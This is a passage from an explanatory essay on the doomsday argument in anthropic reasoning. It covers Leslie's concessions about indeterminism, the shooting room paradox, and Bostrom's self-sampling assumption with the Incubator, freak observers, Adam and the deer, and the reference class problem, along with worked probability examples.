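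This reply doesn't meet Sober's demand for a justification. Mark Greenberg makes a similar point in *Apocalypse Not Just Now* (London Review of Books), arguing that genuine randomness is uncommon in the world and that we have no general right to treat ourselves as random samples of our species. The prisoners in the painted cells can answer both critics that they need some probability and have no reason to favour one cell over another, but people who know their date of birth can't give quite the same answer.

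### A future that is not yet settled

Leslie makes his largest concession in the companion paper, where he admits that if the world is radically indeterministic, it could be wrong to treat one's place in time like a name drawn from a hat. When my name is drawn, there is already a fact about how many names remain, but in such a world there may not yet be a fact about how many humans will live.

Leslie limits this concession in three ways. First, some physicists still believe that the world is ultimately deterministic. Second, even if it isn't, chance events may be unlikely to affect a particular outcome, such as whether we survive the present pollution crisis. Third, anyone who calls a long future "highly probable" implies that undetermined events are unlikely to prevent it, so Carter's reasoning still counts strongly against such confidence. Leslie adds that determinism would not make efforts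 to reduce the risks futile.

The third limit is the most important. An example from Leslie's 1996 book, quoted in *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?*, helps to explain it. You are in a room with as many people as will have been born before 2150. A second room can hold ninety thousand times more. God throws two dice, and unless they land double six, he will also create enough people to fill the second room.

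Leslie says that finding yourself in the small room is evidence of a double six if you suspect that the dice are loaded, but not if you know that they are fair and that nothing determines the throw in advance. In that case the probability stays at 1/36. This concession is surprising, because the random-position premise, applied mechanically, would multiply the odds of a double six by about ninety thousand and give a probability above 99.9%. Leslie thinks the concession weakens the doomsday argument without defeating it, because in real life nobody knows the exact chance that humanity will survive.

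*What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* turns this into a calculation. Suppose every species like ours ends after either 200 billion or 200 trillion members, and let *x* be the share that end early. Every species has 200 billion early members, so the fraction of all individuals who are early is

1 ÷ (1,000 − 999*x*).

The larger *x* is, the more likely a random individual is to be early. As with Bostrom's restriction on the argument, being early is evidence about *x* only for someone who doesn't already know *x*.

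For example, suppose you think *x* is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, so your initial estimate of the risk is 50%. Being early is about nine times as probable if *x* is 90%, so you should now be about 90% confident that *x* is 90%, which makes the risk about 82%. Evidence of this kind could never raise your estimate above 90%, because that is the highest value of *x* you considered possible. If you instead start by treating all values of *x* from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the risk comes to about 86%. The ordinary urn calculation, also starting from 50%, gives 99.9%.

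This version still treats us as random members of a group, but it doesn't depend on whether the future is already settled. The paper argues that indeterminism was not the real issue, because a deterministic world could also have started differently. Bostrom also rejects Leslie's view that indeterminism seriously weakens the argument. Franceschi's late-filling urn supports both of them to some extent. He treats it as the model for an undetermined future, but in his description the coin has landed before anyone draws a ball. The final number is therefore settled, though unknown, and the odds still do not change.

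### The shooting room

Leslie also devised a puzzle in which the known chance of dying seems to conflict with the proportion of people who die. One person enters a room, and someone throws two fair dice. A double six kills everyone in the room and ends the game. After any other result, they leave safely, a new batch enters, and someone throws the dice again. The new batches contain nine people, then ninety, then nine hundred, so each one brings the total number of people who have entered to ten times what it was.

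Suppose you are called in. The dice are fair, so your chance of dying appears to be 1/36, or just under 3%. But unless the first throw ends the game, exactly 90% of everyone who ever enters will be in the last batch, and everyone in that batch dies. Judged by that proportion, your chance of dying appears to be 90%.

If the game is limited to ten batches, there is about a 75% chance that no double six comes up, in which case a billion people walk out unharmed. When each possible game is weighted by its probability, the average number of deaths is exactly 1/36 of the average number of people who enter. The 90% figure leaves out the games in which everyone survives, which are also the largest.

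Without a limit, the game ends in a double six with probability one, so no such harmless games remain to offset the deadly ones. But the average number of people who enter is then infinite, because the batches grow much faster than the chance of reaching them shrinks. We can therefore no longer calculate an individual's risk by dividing average deaths by average entries, even though the number of people who enter is finite in every game that ends.

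Eckhardt named his 1997 paper after the puzzle, and his question about unborn people applies directly to it. To treat yourself as a random member of everyone who will ever enter, you must give weight to later batches that will exist only if your batch survives its dice roll. He returned to the doomsday argument in *Paradoxes in Probability Theory* (2012), a short book with a part headed "Anthropic Fallacies".

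Bartha and Hitchcock (1999), in *The shooting-room paradox and conditionalizing on measurably challenged sets*, show that only the argument for 1/36 is valid under the standard rules of probability. Under those rules, the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their separate probabilities. If we allow non-standard probabilities, both arguments are legitimate, but they apply at different stages. Your probability of death starts at 1/36 and rises to 90% when you take into account an event that has zero probability or no well-defined probability.

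A player who keeps to ordinary probability should therefore answer 1/36, which fits what Leslie says about God's fair dice. Most players die in the last batch, but that does not make the next throw more dangerous. Similarly, if a population grows fast enough until a disaster ends it, most of its members will live near the end even when the risk to each generation is small.

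## How did Bostrom refine the premise?

Leslie defended his premise mainly through examples and stated it loosely, as a preference for thinking of one's position as "fairly typical". Nick Bostrom made it an explicit rule in his doctoral thesis, *Observational Selection Effects and Probability* (2000), and developed it further in *Anthropic Bias* (2002). His rule, the self-sampling assumption (SSA), is that one should reason as if one were a random sample from all the observers in one's reference class. The reference class is the set of observers from which one treats oneself as drawn. *The Doomsday Argument* presents SSA as a more exact version of Leslie's "rather vague idea".

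For any property F and any possible world w, the rule amounts to

P(I have F | w) = (observers in my class who have F in w) ÷ (all observers in my class in w).

If the class is all humans and F is having birth rank r, the formula gives Leslie's 1/N. The doomsday premise is therefore one application of a general rule, which Bostrom can defend with cases unrelated to human extinction. Anyone using the formula must also decide which observers to count, a choice that Leslie's wording left implicit.

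In his thesis, Bostrom already reports that the self-sampling assumption (SSA) has consequences even stranger than doomsday, and he proposes a modified rule that avoids them. He was not trying to rescue the doomsday argument.

### The Incubator

The simplest support for SSA is the case of the hundred prisoners, ninety of them in blue cells. *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption* extends the case by raising the number of blue cells from 90 to 91, 92 and so on. At 100, every prisoner can deduce that their own cell is blue. Under SSA, their confidence approaches certainty gradually as the number approaches 100, which is the natural result.

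*Antropocentric Bias* replaces the people in Leslie's emerald case with green balls, some from a small group and some from a large one. A green ball of unknown origin still probably came from the large group, so the easy cases may need only ordinary statistics and have little to do with observers. However, the total number of people or balls is known in all of these cases, unlike in the doomsday argument.

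Bostrom uses a thought experiment called the Incubator to test cases where the total number of people is unknown. In an otherwise empty world, a machine tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the machine creates one room containing a man with a black beard. If it lands heads, the machine creates that room and a second one containing a man with a white beard. The rooms are dark, and everyone knows the set-up. You are in one of the rooms. How confident should you be that the coin landed tails, first in the dark and then after the light comes on and you see that your beard is black?

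It is tempting to answer 1/2 both times, because the coin is fair. But a white beard would have proved heads, so a black one has to count against heads to some extent, as in the amnesia case. SSA determines the extent. A black beard is certain if the coin landed tails and has a probability of 1/2 if it landed heads, so

P(tails | black) = (1/2 × 1) ÷ (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3.

Someone who also accepts SIA gives the smaller population a probability of 1/3 in the dark and 1/2 after seeing their black beard in the light. The case is a simple version of the doomsday argument. The black beard corresponds to an early birth rank, which someone will have whether the population turns out small or large.

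Suppose that heads would have put a rock in the second room instead of a man. You could not have found yourself being the rock, so learning that you are the man in the first room is no evidence about the coin, and the probability of heads goes back to 1/2. The probability you should give to heads therefore depends on what the second room would have contained, even though you know you are not in it.

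This is the reference class problem, and it arises only when the total is in doubt. If polar bears occupied ten of the ninety blue cells, a prisoner would leave those cells out and put the chance of being in a blue one at 80/90. He would get the same figure if the ten held humans with a birthmark he lacks, although they clearly belong to the class. He can't leave cells out this way when the total is unknown. Bostrom lists chimpanzees, Neanderthals, people who can't follow the argument and superintelligent computers as borderline cases. For the doomsday argument, it matters whether our remote descendants are more like the white-bearded man or the rock.

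### Freak observers

Bostrom's main scientific case concerns the faint microwave radiation left over from the early universe. Astronomers measure its temperature as about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. A rival theory might put the true figure at 3.1. In a large enough universe, someone will observe 2.7 even if the rival theory is true. Black holes, for example, will occasionally emit a brain with a false memory of having read 2.7 off an instrument. Bostrom calls such people freak observers.

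The statement "someone observes 2.7" is then practically certain on both theories, so it supports neither. The same holds for any other observation, so no measurement could count against any theory of a very large universe. *The Self-Sampling Assumption in Science* avoids this by treating the evidence as the fact that *we* observe 2.7. Under SSA, the probability of this is the share of observers who see that value. That share is large if the true temperature is 2.7 and tiny if it is 3.1, so the measurement strongly supports 2.7, as cosmologists assume.

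This supports SSA better than any of the thought experiments about prisoners, because cosmologists actually test theories of very large universes. Bostrom claims only that they need SSA "or something like it", and this qualification matters once he starts to change the rule.

### People who would exist anyway

SSA counts everyone in the class, including people whose existence has nothing to do with the question. Bostrom had worked out the effect of this in his 1996 paper. Suppose a thousand people exist in any case, and a coin toss adds ten more on heads or one more on tails. You discover that you are one of those added. The probability of this was 10/1,010 on heads and 1/1,001 on tails, so the discovery favours heads by about 10 to 1.

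Next you learn that you were the first person added. There is a first person either way, but you had only a 1/10 chance of being that person if the coin landed heads. The two effects nearly cancel, and the odds of heads to tails become

(10/1,010 × 1/10) : (1/1,001 × 1) = 1,001 : 1,010.

Without the thousand others, everyone would have been among those added, so finding that you were one of them would have been no evidence. Learning that you were first would then have favoured tails by 10 to 1, which is the usual doomsday shift. With only ten others, the same calculation favours tails by 20 to 11. The more people there are whose existence doesn't depend on the coin, the weaker the shift.

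Leslie accepted a cancellation of this kind if the coin is tossed many times, because groups of both sizes would then actually exist, but not if it is tossed only once. Bostrom replied that the cancellation depends on the number of people who exist whatever the outcome, not on the number of tosses.

For the human race, these other people would be intelligent aliens. *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument* supposes we know that there are a million civilisations with 200 billion members each and a million with 200 trillion each. Most observers live in the large ones, so finding that I am human multiplies the odds that humanity is one of them by a thousand. Finding that I am among the first 200 billion humans divides those odds by a thousand. The two changes cancel, so I keep the estimate I had from ordinary evidence about war and disease.

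Bostrom concludes that the doomsday calculation must include everyone in the reference class, a condition he calls the no-outsider requirement. Leslie rejects it. The requirement doesn't defeat the doomsday argument at present, because we know of no alien civilisations, let alone how long they last. But it makes the argument depend on who else exists and whether they belong in our reference class.

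### Adam and the deer

The rule also has stranger results. In *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, Bostrom imagines that Adam and Eve are the only people so far and know that if they have a child, they will have billions of descendants. Adam is tired of hunting. He and Eve have a foolproof way of producing a child, and they firmly resolve to use it unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning. On ordinary evidence, the chance that such a deer will appear is one in ten thousand.

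If the deer comes, Adam and Eve will be the only humans ever, so Adam was certain to be among the first two. If it doesn't, and there will be two billion humans in all, his chance of being among the first two was one in a billion. Adam's early position therefore multiplies the odds of a deer by a billion, from 9,999 to 1 against to about 100,000 to 1 in favour. He can rest and expect a deer to come, apparently because he has gained the power to summon one.

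Bostrom argues that Adam has no such power. An onlooker outside the reference class, who knew all the same facts but was not one of the first two humans, would still put the chance of a deer at one in ten thousand. Adam's resolution is a sign of the deer in the way a falling barometer is a sign of rain. It doesn't cause the deer to come, and it is a sign only to Adam. We know that many people were born later, so if he had tried the plan, almost certainly no deer would have come. Like the ten prisoners in red cells, he would have reasoned correctly but reached a false conclusion because his position was unusual.

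This removes the magic, but Adam should still *expect* the deer, and Bostrom finds that hard to accept. The problem also arises in another of his cases, in which a future world government plans to increase the human population enormously if certain dangerous gamma-ray bursts reach Earth. If the government is sure to carry out the plan, it can use the same reasoning to become confident that the bursts won't happen.

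In a similar case, Eve concludes that she will almost certainly not become pregnant. Leslie resisted this case, again because the future may not yet be settled. Bostrom answers that we can still judge SSA by what it would imply if we knew the world was deterministic.

The defence of Adam's reasoning depends on him knowing something the onlooker doesn't. In 1997, Leslie argued that probabilities can differ between observers even when their knowledge doesn't. In his example, a hundred women are split into a group of 95 and a group of five, and a coin toss decides which group is called Heads. An outsider should think it 50% likely that the Heads group is the larger one, but according to Leslie any woman in that group should think it 95% likely. Bostrom, in *Observer-Relative Chances in Anthropic Reasoning?*, replies that a woman should be 95% confident that *her own* group is larger. Until she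 learns her group's name, she should be only 50% confident that the Heads group is larger. Once she learns the name, she knows something the outsider may not, so there is no paradox.

### Observer-moments

In *Observation Selection Theory*, Bostrom looks for a rule that handles freak observers without implying that Adam should expect a deer. He divides each observer into observer-moments, which are brief stretches of experience. His strong self-sampling assumption is that one should reason as if one's present observer-moment were a random sample from all the observer-moments in its reference class. For example, someone with severe amnesia who spends two hours in one room and then one hour in another should always be two-thirds confident of being in the first.

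The rule gives each possible observer-moment that fits the evidence a weight equal to the prior probability of its world divided by the number of moments in that world that belong to its class. Rescaling these weights to add up to one gives the posterior probabilities.

In a new version of the Incubator, each man spends an hour in the dark and then an hour with the light on, and each hour counts as one observer-moment. There are two moments if the coin landed tails and four if it landed heads. If they all belong to one class, the moment when a man knows his beard is black gets a weight of 1/2 ÷ 2 = 1/4 for tails and 1/2 ÷ 4 = 1/8 for heads, so the probability of tails is 2/3, as before.

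But this moment could form a class of its own, because a man who has seen his beard no longer has the same uncertainty as a man in the dark. Its weight would then be 1/2 ÷ 1 for both outcomes, and the probability of tails would stay at 1/2. This reasoning differs from SIA because the men in the dark also give tails 1/2, whereas SIA would have them start at 1/3.

The same reasoning applies to the deer. Adam's descendants would know that no deer had come, which is some reason to place them in a different class from Adam on that morning. If they are in a different class, their number no longer makes his situation improbable, and the chance of a deer stays at one in ten thousand. Similarly, if people in the distant future are outside our class, a long human history no longer makes our position surprising, and the doomsday shift disappears.

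An obvious objection is that a man in the dark can already work out that *if* his beard is black, the probability of tails is 2/3, so he should adopt that figure when the light comes on and he sees that it is black. Bostrom replies that the man has lost information as well as gained it. He can no longer truthfully think "this is a moment at which I don't know the colour of my beard", so his new evidence is not just the old evidence with a fact added.

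Under that reply, the man in the dark can predict that his probability for tails will fall, on average, from 1/2 to 3/8. He has a 3/4 chance of finding a black beard, after which he will still give tails 1/2, and a 1/4 chance of finding a white one, after which he will give it zero. But the proof in the amnesia case assumed that a reasonable person cannot expect such a change. Bostrom needs the lost information to justify an exception, and he claims only to have shown that separate classes are "an open possibility".

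For this reason Bostrom calls the doomsday argument inconclusive rather than refuted. Someone who accepts that Adam should expect the deer may keep all observer-moments in one class and accept the doomsday shift too. Bostrom thinks the argument fails because nobody is obliged to use so wide a class.

### Is the choice of class arbitrary?

Although redrawing the reference class can make a conclusion disappear, Bostrom argues that some choices of class are clearly wrong. Suppose my class contains only observer-moments that I couldn't tell apart from my own. Everyone in it observes a temperature of 2.7 kelvin whichever theory is true, so the problem of freak observers returns. At the other extreme, a class of "humans and oak trees" is too wide, since I could not have turned out to be an oak.

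A class can also fail because of how it refers to the person using it. If I count only humans born in the same week as me or later, I will be among the earliest members whenever I live. Leslie, following a suggestion of Carter's, was willing to allow this class. He thought it harmless because the prior probability of humanity ending in any particular week is so low. Bostrom points out that this prior stays the same whichever class I choose, while the size of the shift changes, so a low prior can't give the right answer for every class.

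Many choices remain between these extremes, so *Observation Selection Theory Applied* ranks arguments by how much they assume about the reference class. The solution to the problem of freak observers works with any reasonable class even slightly wider than the narrowest. The doomsday argument needs a class that includes people in the far future, who may have very different concerns and even different kinds of brain, so Bostrom considers it much weaker. It is stronger as an argument against a future containing vast numbers of people much like us than as an argument against any long future at all.

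Bostrom expects some subjective choice to remain in defining the reference class, and compares it to the choice of prior probabilities, about which reasonable people also differ. The comparison is only partly helpful, because people with different priors usually move closer to agreement as evidence accumulates, whereas each of us has only one position in human history to learn from. Bostrom's main reason for narrowing the class is that a wide one gives results he finds implausible, so someone who accepts those results has no strong reason to narrow it.

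Reducing Suffering's *Anthropics without Reference Classes* proposes to avoid choosing a reference class by thinking of oneself as all of one's copies at once and using ordinary prior probabilities to decide between hypotheses. But in a sufficiently large universe, copies of us would measure the background radiation at 2.7 K whichever theory of it is true, so this approach needs some other way to explain why the measurement favors one theory over the other.

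The choice of reference class still affects work in cosmology. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* considers how much of the universe could be "infected", and so no longer home to observers like us. If we take it as given that we live in an uninfected region, SSA does little to help us estimate the infected share, because some observers would be in our position whether that share was large or small.

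Brewer and colleagues argue that the reference class problem is only apparent. Suppose Alice treats herself as drawn from all members of our species, *Homo sapiens*, who will ever live. The doomsday factor is then one divided by their number. If she is drawn instead from the whole genus *Homo*, which includes Neanderthals, the factor is one divided by the genus's larger total, which equals the original factor multiplied by our species' share of the genus. Brewer and colleagues treat that share as a further unknown, and conclude that the choice of class makes no real difference as long as the class covers everyone the question is about. They consider Bostrom's narrow class a mistake because it leaves out the future people whose number is in question.

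Their conclusion holds if our species' share doesn't depend on how many members it will have. But if we know how many others there are, a larger total for our species also means a larger share, which offsets the doomsday factor. Bostrom's coin toss shows how much this can matter. If I count myself as a random member of only the group the toss added, learning that I was first favours tails by 10 to 1. If I also include the thousand people who existed anyway, the odds are almost even, although both classes include everyone whose number is in doubt.
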